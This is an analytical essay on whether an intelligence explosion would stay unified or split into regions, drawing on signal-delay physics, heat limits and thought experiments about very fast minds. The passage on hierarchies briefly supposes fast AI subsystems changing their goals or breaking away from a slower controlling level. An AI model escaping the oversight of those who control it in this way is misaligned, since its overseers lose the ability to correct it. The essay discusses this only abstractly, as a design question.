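# Whether an intelligence explosion would stay unified or split into separate regions

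## What it would mean for an intelligence explosion to stay unified or split

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. The systems involved would be in different places, and a result would take time to travel between them and longer to put to use. If progress became fast enough, a region might have moved on before its neighbours' results arrived, and what people often describe as a single event might become several separate developments. No complete theory of this possibility exists, but parts of one can be found in physics, economics, history and computer engineering.

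Suppose an AI system in a Virginia data center finds a change to its training procedure that halves the computing power needed to train a new model. A message describing the change would reach a data center in Western Australia, almost exactly on the other side of the Earth, in about a tenth of a second. But before the Australian site could benefit, someone in Virginia would have to check that the improvement is real, and the owner would have to be willing to share it. The Australians would then have to trust the message, adapt the change to their own hardware and code, and train a model with it, which may take months. Sending them a finished model would save the training but little else. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download, fills about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just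 4 months behind*. Copying it over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second would take about two minutes, over a thousand times as long as the signal itself takes to arrive. The receiving site would also need enough chips to run the model, and one recommended set-up for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerator chips.

The name "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good had made the same argument more briefly in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). The argument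 requires only one machine and its successors, but it applies equally to two machines on two continents, each designing its own successors, so it gives no reason to expect one explosion rather than two.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives definitions that can mark the start and end of this period. The start is a system about as able as the median person on most cognitive tasks. The end is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. A superintelligence in this sense may consist of millions of running copies, and the report sets the bar this high partly so that the definition needn't specify where an individual stops and a collective begins.

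### One mind, one pool of technology, one authority

An intelligence explosion could be "unified" in at least three senses. Its systems might form one mind, draw on one shared pool of technology, or serve one authority or set of goals. An explosion can split in any of these respects and stay unified in the others.

To be one mind, the parts have to exchange information closely enough to think as a unit. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible future of "super-collectives", each with a very large number of nearly identical agents that continuously share what they know, even over large distances. Unlike people, identical copies can share what they learn without putting it into words, by pooling the corrections that training makes to their weights. The same report also describes a quite different possibility, in which diverse specialists organise themselves through something like a competitive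 market.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the explosion will almost certainly not take the form of a single titanic mind. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and law. They also report that reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering) generate internal debates among distinct perspectives, and that amplifying these debates improves accuracy. This is decent evidence that groups can out-think their members, but weaker evidence about how many minds an explosion would contain. If one model already holds a debate, counting voices is a poor way to count minds, and how closely the voices are coupled seems a better test. A plural explosion of the kind they expect could also still be unified in its technology, much as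 people in a city share technology even when they disagree.

When regions share a pool of technology, a discovery anywhere soon increases what everyone can do. Distance can prevent this, and so can a lack of the social conditions needed to use a discovery. In a 1998 post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists and technologists, Damien Sullivan wrote that Western countries make products that other countries cannot make even when people there understand them, because the products depend on literacy, reliable contracts and trust between strangers (Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998). Secrecy can have the same effect more directly, by keeping the knowledge itself from spreading.

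Unity of authority is a political matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could govern billions of separate minds and keep its laboratories in sealed compartments that never learn from each other. Today, authority is divided among rival companies and states that build on many of the same published methods. Shared goals can need less communication than the other kinds of unity. Two copies of one system with the same aims might act in concert without exchanging messages, for as long as they stay alike.

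### What theories of the singularity assume about connection

The older term for these ideas, "technological singularity", covers much more than Good's feedback loop. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings from the literature, each with a letter. The right-hand column here shows whether each meaning requires a connected world, which is inferred from the definitions and is not Sandberg's own classification.

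| Type | Meaning | Proponents Sandberg names | Need for one connected process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, Smart | Assumed when the data are world totals |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of the next | Flake | Open |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Open |
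| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Intelligence greater than human appears | Singularity Institute | Open |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge | Open, and different for each observer |
| F. Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Needed for a global superorganism, otherwise open |
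| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes | Sornette, West | Needed, though the connected system may be smaller than the world |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from acceleration to deceleration | Extropian FAQ, Modis | Assumed when one curve stands for the whole |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any | Open |

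The types that assume a single process tend to be the ones supported by historical data. Sandberg notes that attempts to date a singularity from past trends presuppose an ongoing, large-scale process, and that such data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A smooth curve of world output over ten thousand years is therefore poor evidence that a future explosion would be unified. The curve also combines the output of all regions, which can hide differences between them.

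Type F has the most explicit argument for unity. According to Sandberg, Francis Heylighen holds that solutions spread because agents leave them in a shared medium where others find them. A better medium speeds up innovation, and some innovations improve the medium. Heylighen expects this feedback to produce a global superorganism within a relatively short time. The case for a single superorganism weakens if the agents speed up much more than the medium does.

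Sandberg also asks whether type F transitions converge, so that similar circumstances produce similar forms of organisation, or diverge. The answer matters for every kind of split, because two regions that lose contact do not necessarily become different. For example, if there is one best way to build an efficient chip, both may find it.

Sandberg adds two distinctions that cut across the nine types. A singularity may be local, when one entity or small group pulls ahead of everyone else, or global, when the whole economy accelerates together. It may also be fast or slow, with four rough settings: the timescales of computers, hardware development, human life and history. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in a long debate about local versus global, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on local versus distributed explosions.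 A split into regions doesn't quite fit either category. In a regional takeoff, an area accelerates largely on its own results, because results from elsewhere arrive too late or not at all. Several regions might do this at once, with no overall leader and no common economy.

Members of the Extropians list had already discussed something like this possibility in response to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay made "singularity" a common term. Michael Lorrey argued that a singularity is only the horizon of what a given observer can foresee, so it recedes as the observer advances, and people at different stages have different ones. He expected many civilizations to live side by side within each nation, some of them incomprehensible to each other. There would then be many singularities on one planet, with no distance between them. Hal Finney predicted "social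 shear" between people who push forward as fast as they can and others who hang back, because ideas would leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than anyone could implement. This is fair as history, but it doesn't address the worry that the same lag does more harm when growth is faster.

Vinge's favourite of the outcomes was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning an abrupt transition spread over many small interacting processes. On this view, a fast takeoff does not have to be concentrated in one place. None of the posts contains a model of how separate regions would drift apart, or an estimate of how quickly.

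### What a delay has to be compared with

A delay is long or short only relative to some process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often do not hear such short steps, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough for most purposes. The same delay would greatly slow a loop that otherwise took a thousandth of a second.

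For a mind spread over several places, the delay ratio is the time a signal takes to travel between them divided by the time of one basic step of thought. For example, a language model that produces a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) a second takes ten milliseconds per step. Ten steps go by while a signal travels to the far side of the Earth, so the delay ratio is ten. Two machines that far apart would spend most of their time waiting if they needed each other's output at every step, but the delay would hardly matter if they exchanged results once an hour.

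For a shared pool of technology, the relevant delay is the diffusion lag, the time between a discovery in one place and its use in another. The closest thing to a regular measurement of this lag in AI is the gap between the best closed models and the best models with downloadable weights. On December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at 93 days for the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The lag also varies by field, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for hacking and computer defence. These figures are at best a proxy for the diffusion lag, because a follower may rediscover what a leader keeps secret rather than receive it. Still, 93 days is about 80 million times as long as a signal takes to reach the opposite side of the planet, so distance itself currently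 adds almost nothing to the lag.

Whether a lag of that size matters depends on the growth time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to multiply by e, or about 2.7. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, a measure that combines better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. That gives a growth time of a little over five months. During a 93-day lag, a leader growing at this rate would multiply its effective compute by 1.8. If growth became ten times faster and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be about 350. That figure assumes that faster systems are no faster at copying each other, which may well be false. Ord also sees a danger that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

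Growth time also differs from what Ord calls generation time, the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. Generation time ranges from seconds for an AI system that rewrites the software around itself, to months for a better way of training models, to decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. A laboratory that starts a training run every three months loses nothing if news from elsewhere comes a day late, as long as it arrives before the run begins.

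The table gives one-way signal delays. The cable figures assume a straight cable in which light travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two thirds of its speed in empty space. As an illustration, the last column shows how much a quantity growing tenfold a year would gain while the signal travelled.

| Distance | Signal delay, one way | Growth in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Across a city (50 km of fibre) | 0.25 milliseconds | 2 parts in 100 billion |
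| Halfway round the Earth by fibre (20,000 km) | 0.1 seconds | 7 parts in a billion |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 9 parts in 100 million |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 0.001 to 0.01 percent |
| The Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | about 16,000-fold |

At present growth rates, then, signal delay alone would matter to a shared pool of technology only over the distances between stars. For it to matter across the Earth, the growth time would have to fall from five months to roughly a second, more than ten million times shorter. Delay would become a problem much earlier for a single mind with parts on two continents, because its steps of thought can already be shorter than the delay between those parts.

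## Physical limits: how signal delay bounds a fast system

To calculate the delay ratio for a system of a given size, Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, uses this formula:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The signal delay is the system's length divided by the signal speed, and S is the number of steps that pass while a message crosses the system. If S is well below one, every part can receive the latest information from every other part before taking its next step. If S is a thousand, a part that needs a number from the far end waits a thousand steps, or two thousand if it has to request the number first. S rises when the system gets larger, or when its parts get faster and its size stays the same.

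Using very round numbers, Sandberg takes a human brain to be 0.1 metres long, with nerve signals that travel at 100 metres a second and a step of one millisecond. A signal then crosses the brain in a millisecond, so S is about 1. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a range of 0.1 to 10, based on delays from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds and neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second. For a microprocessor, the 1999 paper gives 0.001 to 0.01, while the post gives 0.3 for a chip whose signals travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Part of that difference comes from the assumed signal speed, though Sandberg already saw delay as a growing problem for chip designers in 1999.

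The figure for the Internet, about 3, needs more correction. Sandberg assumes a length of 1,000 kilometres, less than the distance from London to Rome, and signals that travel close to the speed of light. The paper doesn't state a step time, but a ratio of 3 implies about a millisecond. The same passage mentions intercontinental delays of hundreds of milliseconds, which would put S in the hundreds if steps take a millisecond. The table recomputes the ratio for a cable halfway round the Earth.

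| System | Length | Signal speed | Step | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | 1 |
| Microprocessor | 1 cm | 30,000 km/s | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Internet, Sandberg's length | 1,000 km | 300,000 km/s | 1 millisecond | 3 |
| Internet, halfway round the Earth | 20,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 1 millisecond | 100 |
| The same cable, with steps as short as a chip's | 20,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 1 nanosecond | 100 million |

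Even a small computer can have a high ratio. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as the laws of physics permit. Each of its bits can flip about 10^19 times a second, while a signal takes on the order of a nanosecond to cross the litre, so the ratio S is roughly ten billion. Reducing S to one would require compressing the kilogram into a black hole.

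### The largest system that can stay in step

In some computations, every part needs the results of every other part's previous step. For these, S must not exceed one, which limits the system's size. A signal traveling at the speed of light, c, takes 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R. That time can't exceed the step time t, so R can be at most ct/2. If a part has to send a request and receive a reply within one step, the limit halves to ct/4.

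With nanosecond steps, ct is 30 centimetres, so the sphere can have a radius of at most 15 centimetres. With femtosecond steps, which are a million times shorter, it would be smaller than a bacterium. A sphere with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, needs at least 0.04 seconds per step, so it can take at most about 25 steps a second. A network on the Earth's surface could take only about ten steps a second, or five if each step includes a reply, because its cables go round the planet and light travels more slowly in glass.

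Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* gives the maximum distance as t/c, apparently a misprint, since dividing a time by a speed does not produce a length. The paper's own examples (about a foot for a nanosecond, 300 nanometres for a femtosecond) use the correct form, ct.

The relevant timescale for a mind is the time it takes to act as a whole, which Sandberg puts at hundreds of milliseconds for a human, longer than a neuron takes to fire. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so a software mind running at human speed could spread over about that distance before delays slowed it down. The distance shrinks in proportion to how many times faster than a human the mind runs. At a thousand times human speed, the mind would have to fit within 30 kilometres, roughly the size of a large city. At a million times, the speed usual in thought experiments about accelerated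 societies, it would have to fit within 30 metres.

These limits are strict only for work that needs every part at every step. Much computing does not, and engineers routinely build machines with a high S by giving the parts something useful to do while they wait.

### Why heat favours large, slow machines

Packing a computer tightly reduces signal delay, but heat limits how tightly it can be packed. A spherical computer produces heat throughout its volume, which grows with the cube of the radius, and loses it through its surface, which grows with the square, so beyond some size it melts.

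The Jupiter brain of Sandberg's blog post is a hypothetical computer on the scale of a planet, and the post calculates how large such a machine could become if it cooled itself only by radiating. Suppose it produces P watts in each cubic metre. The total is P × 4πR³/3. A surface at temperature T radiates at most 4πR² × σT⁴, where σ is a constant of nature (the Stefan–Boltzmann constant). The two are equal when

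R = 3σT⁴ / P

Sandberg sets the temperature T at 3,600 kelvin, above which molecular matter melts. A ball that generated as much heat per unit volume as a present-day processor, 100 watts per cubic centimetre, could have a radius of only 29 centimetres. With the heat output of brain tissue, the radius could reach 2 kilometres. For quantum-dot logic, a proposed circuit design that computes with single electrons on tiny islands of material, the limit is 470 metres.

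Running the circuits more slowly allows a much larger machine. Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat, but a reversible computer, which uses only steps that could also run backwards, avoids most of this heat. The energy it loses per operation falls in proportion to its speed. It also performs fewer operations per second, so its heat output falls with the square of the speed. At about 3 percent of full speed, the circuits produce a thousandth of the heat, and the maximum radius grows a thousandfold, to 470 kilometres.

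The parts that can stay in step grow much less, because their radius is proportional to the step time, which has become about 32 times longer. The table gives an example in which the circuits are assumed to take one picosecond per step at full speed. Sandberg uses that switching time for a different design in the 1999 paper.

| | Full speed | About 3% of full speed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per cubic metre | 62,000 watts | 62 watts | 1,000 times less |
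| Maximum radius of the machine | 470 m | 470 km | 1,000 times more |
| Maximum radius of a synchronized part | 0.15 mm | 4.7 mm | 32 times more |
| Number of such parts | 3 × 10^19 | 10^24 | about 30,000 times more |
| Computation per second, whole machine | 1 (reference) | 32 million | 32 million times more |

The larger machine does far more computing, and each synchronized part holds about 30,000 times as much material as before. But the machine's total volume has grown a billionfold, so it also has about 30,000 times as many separate parts. Sandberg concludes that the system becomes less unified as it grows. An owner who wanted the most computation would accept this, but one who wanted a single fast mind would have reason to build a smaller machine.

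The absolute sizes are sensitive to the assumed temperature, because they depend on its fourth power. In the 1999 paper, Sandberg thought a ceiling of about 1,000 kelvin was more likely. That would shrink the two machines to radii of roughly 3 metres and 3 kilometres without changing the ratios between them. Pumps and large radiators would permit bigger machines, but the pipes would take up space and so lengthen the delays.

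This pattern does not depend on quantum dots. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley 2020) derives upper bounds on the sustained computing rate of any machine that takes in power and gives off heat through its surface. For ordinary computers, the bound grows with the square of the machine's radius (R²), so only the equivalent of an outer shell of a large machine can work at any time. For reversible computers, it grows with R^2.5, the same power that Sandberg's figures imply (a thousandfold increase in radius gives a factor of 1,000^2.5, or about 32 million).

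The second part of Earley's work adds a difficulty unrelated to the speed of light. A very large reversible computer has so little energy available per part that its components wander backwards and forwards through their computations, with only a slight drift forwards. Earley compares two components that need to exchange information to two wagons on crossing tracks, where each wagon controls the other's barrier and both must reach the crossing at the same moment. The first to arrive cannot wait, because it would have to repeatedly erase its record of how long it had waited, and erasing information uses energy. It therefore usually rolls back, and the wagons return to the crossing until they arrive together.

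A component working alone makes progress at a rate proportional to b, the strength of the forward drift. Exchanges between components happen at a rate proportional to b², because both components have to be in the right place at once. The drift weakens with the square root of the machine's radius, so a thousandfold increase in radius slows independent work about 32 times and communication about 1,000 times. Earley says communication tends to "freeze out" as the machine grows. The designer can avoid the extra slowdown by letting only a small share of the components communicate at any moment and giving those a larger share of the energy. Today's computers use far more energy than this theory requires, so their parts can easily wait for each other. Near the thermodynamic limit, the result gives a second reason, besides signal delay, to expect very large machines to be loosely connected.

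### Can a hierarchy hold a large system together?

Sandberg also responds to this argument by suggesting that a large system might consist of small, fast parts that are synchronized internally and exchange messages on slower timescales, with upper levels coordinating them more slowly still. The idea comes from the brain, where low-level systems handle most perception and movement quickly on their own, and slower, higher-level systems step in to regulate them. The conscious mind often attributes to itself things that lower levels did several hundred milliseconds earlier, and it experiences itself as one despite the delays. With more levels, much larger minds might do the same. To a civilization organised this way, the outside world could seem to move at a convenient speed, even if it seemed frozen to individual members.

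This proposal would need fewer levels than one might expect. For example, a local part with a radius of up to 15 centimetres could take one step per nanosecond, while a top level spanning a planet could take 25 steps a second. Each local part would then take about 40 million steps for every step at the top. If every level ran a hundred times more slowly than the one below, four levels above the local parts would be enough to cover that difference.

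The hierarchy still allows coordination on matters that change slowly. The top level could divide up energy, set long-term aims or decide which large projects to begin, since none of these decisions has to be made within a microsecond. Human institutions already work like this. Sandberg's example is constitutions, which change slowly and underlie laws, policies, social norms and fashions, each of which changes at its own pace.

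According to control theory, this works only if the controller can respond before the thing it controls gets out of hand. A helmsman who reacts too late oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. An upper level must likewise notice a problem, understand it and get instructions to the right place before the problem outgrows them. The hierarchy can survive as long as its parts speed up only in matters they can settle among themselves. It is in danger when something that concerns the whole system, such as a change in one part's goals, can happen at local speed.

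The system cannot act as a unit at the speed of its parts. If a local step felt like one second, each top-level step would feel like about fifteen months. Two distant parts that met the same problem would both solve it, perhaps in incompatible ways, long before either heard from the other. The top level could then choose between the solutions, but it could not help find them. The planet-wide "mind" would relate to its members something like the way a slow government relates to its citizens.

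The comparison with the brain also supports much less than the proposal needs. The conscious mind is perhaps a few hundred times slower than a neuron, not 40 million times, and brain regions cannot leave and survive elsewhere. Sandberg's own later paper gives a reason to worry about parts that can. If local processing speeds up and communication does not, organisations have stronger reasons to decentralise, their "provinces" can rebel faster, and the centre holds back subsystems that may then gain by breaking away. This is the weakest point of the hierarchy reply, because although the parts can stay loyal despite the delay, it limits what the top level can do if they don't.

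### Delay and bandwidth

Delay is how long the first bit of a message takes to arrive, and bandwidth is how many bits arrive each second after that. The total delivery time is the delay plus the time the remaining bits take to arrive, which is roughly the message's size divided by the bandwidth. It therefore depends mostly on delay for short messages and on bandwidth for long ones.

Bandwidth can still improve enormously. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^21 bits a second for a one-watt transmitter and a receiver one metre apart, each with an area of one square metre. That is ten billion times the capacity of a 100-gigabit link. Delay can hardly improve, because sending signals through empty space instead of glass fibre would save only a third of the time. Sandberg cites the network engineer David Clark, who said that money can fix bandwidth problems but not delay.

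Transferring Kimi K3 to the far side of the Earth takes two minutes mainly because bandwidth is limited. A link with a thousand times the capacity would cut this to about an eighth of a second. That is close to the signal delay of a tenth of a second, so further increases in capacity would save very little time. Sandberg mentions a rule of thumb that users' bandwidth grows by 50 percent a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 17 years. With enough bandwidth, a region could receive everything that another region there knew, but the information would always be a tenth of a second old.

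Bandwidth also takes up space. The 1999 paper describes a diamond computer called Zeus, with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and processors 0.3 millimetres across. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres thick around an interior full of connections. Only one link in a hundred is long-distance, yet the wiring fills about 2,200 times the volume of the processors. If every processor were linked to every other, the number of links would grow with the sixth power of the radius. Heavy wiring pushes processors apart, so adding bandwidth this way may also add delay.

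### Communication limits and the intelligence explosion

In January 2011 Sandberg asked the Extropians list what would most limit the speed at which intelligence can amplify itself, and listed seven candidates, including bandwidth and light-speed lags. The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that none of the seven was likely to prevent an explosion. They used "explosion" to mean a rise from human level to 100 or 1,000 times that level, and declined to predict what would happen beyond it.

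Loosemore and Goertzel argue that neurons are slow because evolution had to build brains from fluid-filled pipes and molecular gates, so a machine with the same basic design in silicon and copper could run perhaps a thousand times faster. Light-speed delay would prevent this only if the brain's design reached the limits of biology and the limits set by light at almost the same point, which they consider an implausible coincidence. The delay ratio supports them, because light travels three million times faster than the nerve signals in Sandberg's example. A machine the size of a brain could therefore run up to three million times faster before S returned to 1.

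That margin depends on the machine staying small. A machine 30 metres long, 300 times the length of a brain, has room for a speedup of about 10,000. One that spans 3,000 kilometres has a ratio of 10 even at the speed of neurons. The argument therefore applies to a mind in one building but not to a single mind spread across a continent.

Loosemore and Goertzel expect limited bandwidth between AI systems to matter little, because research divides into many separate problems and a system waiting for a message can work on something else. They are more concerned about bandwidth within a system, because enlarging working memory could quickly require an impractical amount if every element had to connect with every other. Even then, they argue, the system could first become much faster without thinking more deeply.

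They were asking whether communication limits would stop an explosion, not whether those limits would divide it. Their reason for dismissing bandwidth between systems as a limit even makes a division easier to imagine. If research can be split up so well that laboratories rarely need to wait for each other, a laboratory that loses contact can carry on for a long time. In a reply published with the 2012 version of the article, the futurist Peter Bishop points out that the article sometimes assumes a single machine and sometimes a set of communicating machines, and that the choice between them is an important assumption.

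Signal delay also limits how growth can accelerate. Ord proves that if each pass through the feedback loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however much each pass adds. Distance imposes such a minimum on any loop that runs between distant places. A loop that needs a reply from the other side of the Earth takes at least a fifth of a second, while one inside a building 200 metres long could in principle take two millionths of a second. Neither delay is a practical constraint today, but if the other steps ever became fast enough for signal delay to matter, the smaller loop could keep accelerating after the planet-wide one had reached its limit.

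## Thought experiments: societies of minds running a million times faster

To a mind running a million times faster than a human brain, every delay in the outside world would seem a million times longer. Jacob Cannell (2011), in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, argued that a society of much faster minds would split into many separate cultures, even if they all lived on one planet connected by excellent cables. No existing mind is nearly that fast. A language model that writes a hundred tokens a second is perhaps thirty times as fast as a person speaking. At thirty times human speed, the signal delay to the far side of the Earth would feel like three seconds, which would make conversation awkward but be harmless for almost everything else.

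### How faster thought makes the world larger

Cannell uses a version of the delay ratio in which the basic step is a millisecond, about the shortest time between two firings of a neuron. When messengers travelled on foot, news took months to cross a continent, so the ratio was more than a billion. Each group developed new ideas and small changes to old beliefs much faster than these could reach distant groups, so customs drifted apart and dialects turned into languages. Horses, books, printing and finally electronics lowered the ratio. A message now takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world, so the ratio is a few hundred. Cannell believes that cultures have begun to converge, though the trend is hard to measure.

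In this thought experiment, minds speed up but signals do not. A brain runs about a thousand neuron cycles per second of thought, so a circuit with a similar design and a billion cycles per second would think a million times faster and live through a subjective year every 32 seconds. Light would seem to travel 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner. The mind could hold a conversation only with others in the same building. Reaching a distant website would take a subjective day or two, so it would do better to store most of the Internet locally. Even copying it would be slow, because a connection of a gigabyte per second would deliver only a kilobyte per subjective second. The delay ratio would be about 100 million, which Cannell likens to conditions in the Roman Empire and in America before the telegraph.

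At a speedup of a billion, the ratio reaches 100 billion, which is comparable to prehistory. Society would be affected as if the Earth had grown to billions of times its size, and whole civilizations could run through their histories in a moment of ordinary time. Cannell concludes that strong singletons would be unlikely or impossible at such speeds, as would looser systems such as global governments and modern markets.

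Several of the post's numbers for this speed are wrong. Light would cover 30 centimetres in a subjective second, not 300 as Cannell says. In one cycle of the post's assumed 100-gigahertz circuit, it would cover 3 millimetres, not 3 centimetres. The post also allows ten seconds to send a mind of 10^14 bytes across the Atlantic, and equates this with hundreds of thousands of subjective years. Ten seconds are 317 subjective years at this speed. At Cannell's estimate of transatlantic capacity in 2011, 8 terabits a second, the transfer would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years. The figure of hundreds of thousands of years is probably left over from an earlier version, which equated one second with 30,000 subjective years until a reader pointed out that it should be 30.

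These slips don't change the direction of the argument, and the slower light strengthens one part of it. Cannell thought the core of a mind sped up a billion times would have to fit inside a desktop computer. If light has to cross the core within a tenth of a subjective second, the core can be at most 3 centimetres long.

The historical comparisons are rougher than they look. A ratio of 100 million corresponds to a delay of 28 hours. Letters took far longer than that to cross the Roman Empire, so a million-fold society on Earth would be much better connected than Rome was. But at a speedup of about ten million, a delay of 200 to 300 milliseconds already feels like a month, so the conditions that Cannell calls prehistoric would arrive well before a speedup of a billion, at which the same delay feels like six to ten years.

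Measuring delay in milliseconds is also a problem because neurons fire on that timescale, while languages and customs change over years and centuries. Cannell says that the Indo-European languages and cultures spread and diverged over five or six thousand years. At a million-fold speedup, five thousand subjective years take less than two days, but in that time about 1.6 million messages could cross the planet one after another, and any number could travel in parallel. Prehistoric peoples had nothing like this. One of the post's commenters remarked that human messengers were expensive as well as slow, and that a fair analogy with prehistory would need armies of people who only carried messages across continents. Cannell replied to a similar comment that bandwidth also shrinks as minds speed up. That is true of any given cable, but people can lay more cables.

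### Henson's communities 300 metres across

Keith Henson's *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* reaches a similar result by asking how far apart two fast minds could be and still chat. Henson imagines people who have moved their minds into computers and compete to think faster because intelligence is sexually attractive. This competition pushes them all close to the highest speed the hardware allows, which he takes to be about a million times human speed, and possibly a hundred times more.

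Henson allows two subjective seconds for a remark to travel and an answer to come back. Light can travel 300,000 kilometres and return in two seconds, but for minds running a million times faster, that distance shrinks to 300 metres. The community therefore lives on the surface of a sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean, where cold water is plentiful. If each mind occupies a 10-centimetre cube, an estimate based on work by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, then 100 fit into a square metre and 28 million fit on the sphere's surface of about 283,000 square metres. Each mind draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as a human brain, and a litre of seawater a second carries away its heat, warming by about 5 degrees.

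Surface area shrinks with the square of the diameter, so every further tenfold speedup cuts the population a hundredfold. A community running at 100,000 times human speed could have 2.8 billion members, one at ten million times could have 280,000, and one at a hundred million times could have 2,800. Henson calls this a "physics-enforced oligarchy" and asks whether anyone would want to leave a slum running at 100,000 times human speed for an elite community running at a million.

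The population figures depend on cooling as much as on delay. If delay were the only limit, the minds could fill the sphere instead of lining its surface. About 14 billion would fit, 500 times as many as in Henson's community, and each tenfold speedup would cut their number a thousandfold. But the 14 billion would give off some 280 terawatts of heat, more than ten times the power humanity uses today, so a single layer is a sensible choice.

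Delay also doesn't cut the sphere off from its surroundings. A mind at its edge could talk just as easily to neighbours 300 metres away on the outer side. Given enough cooling, minds could cover a large stretch of sea floor, each within easy reach of its own circle of others, with the circles overlapping. The result might resemble a chain of village dialects, in which neighbours understand each other but people at opposite ends do not. Henson needs some further reason why there would be gaps between communities.

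Most of the article's figures for longer distances are too high. The table gives recalculated figures for signals that travel at the full speed of light.

| Round trip, at a million times human speed | Henson's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| To the other side of the Earth, along the surface | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| To the Moon | 2 months | 1 month |
| To the far side of the Earth's orbit | 2,169 years | 63 years |
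| To a spacecraft 10 light-years away | 20 million years | 20 million years |

The error for the Earth's orbit matters because Henson uses that figure to argue against surrounding the Sun with computers, since two thousand years seems too long for a single political unit to wait for an answer. The corrected figure, sixty-three years, is less than a human lifetime. No government could run its daily affairs with that delay, but it could perhaps keep up a treaty. Small communities could also spread without staying in touch. Tim Freeman commented under the article that if each one founded several others like itself, they would fill the universe anyway, as "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

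### Hanson's reply, and the cities of the ems

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems*. An em, short for brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave like the original. Hanson finds most of Henson's numbers reasonable given the assumptions, but he rejects the assumptions. He argues that ems would not reproduce through sex, and that economic competition would weed out those who spent too much on being attractive. Running a million times faster should also cost a million times as much, and most ems might be unable to afford that, just as most people today can't afford to spend like billionaires.

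Hanson argues that the range of conversation has never had much influence on the size of cultures or cities. Cultures held together when messages took weeks, and there are many cultures now even though people can talk across the world with little delay. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. Some unit of organisation among ems might well match their conversational range, but they would also have important dealings on larger scales.

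If cultures can survive weeks of delay, even a million-fold speedup would not divide the Earth. A signal from the Moon would feel like it took about two weeks to arrive, so a culture could include the Moon too. At a billion-fold speedup, however, a message would travel only about 360 kilometres along a cable in what felt like three weeks, so the Earth would have room for many cultures. Hanson's point therefore answers Henson well but is a poor answer to Cannell's most extreme case.

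The argument from cost is less secure. Suppose a task needs a million hours of thought. Either a million ems at human speed or one em at a million times human speed could finish it in an hour, using the same amount of computing. The single em might even be cheaper. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an em needs computing power in proportion to its speed but about the same memory at any speed, so one fast em would use a millionth of the memory of a million slow ones. If faster ems earn proportionally more, cost gives them a reason to stay slow only if it rises more steeply than speed, as the heat from a reversible computer does.

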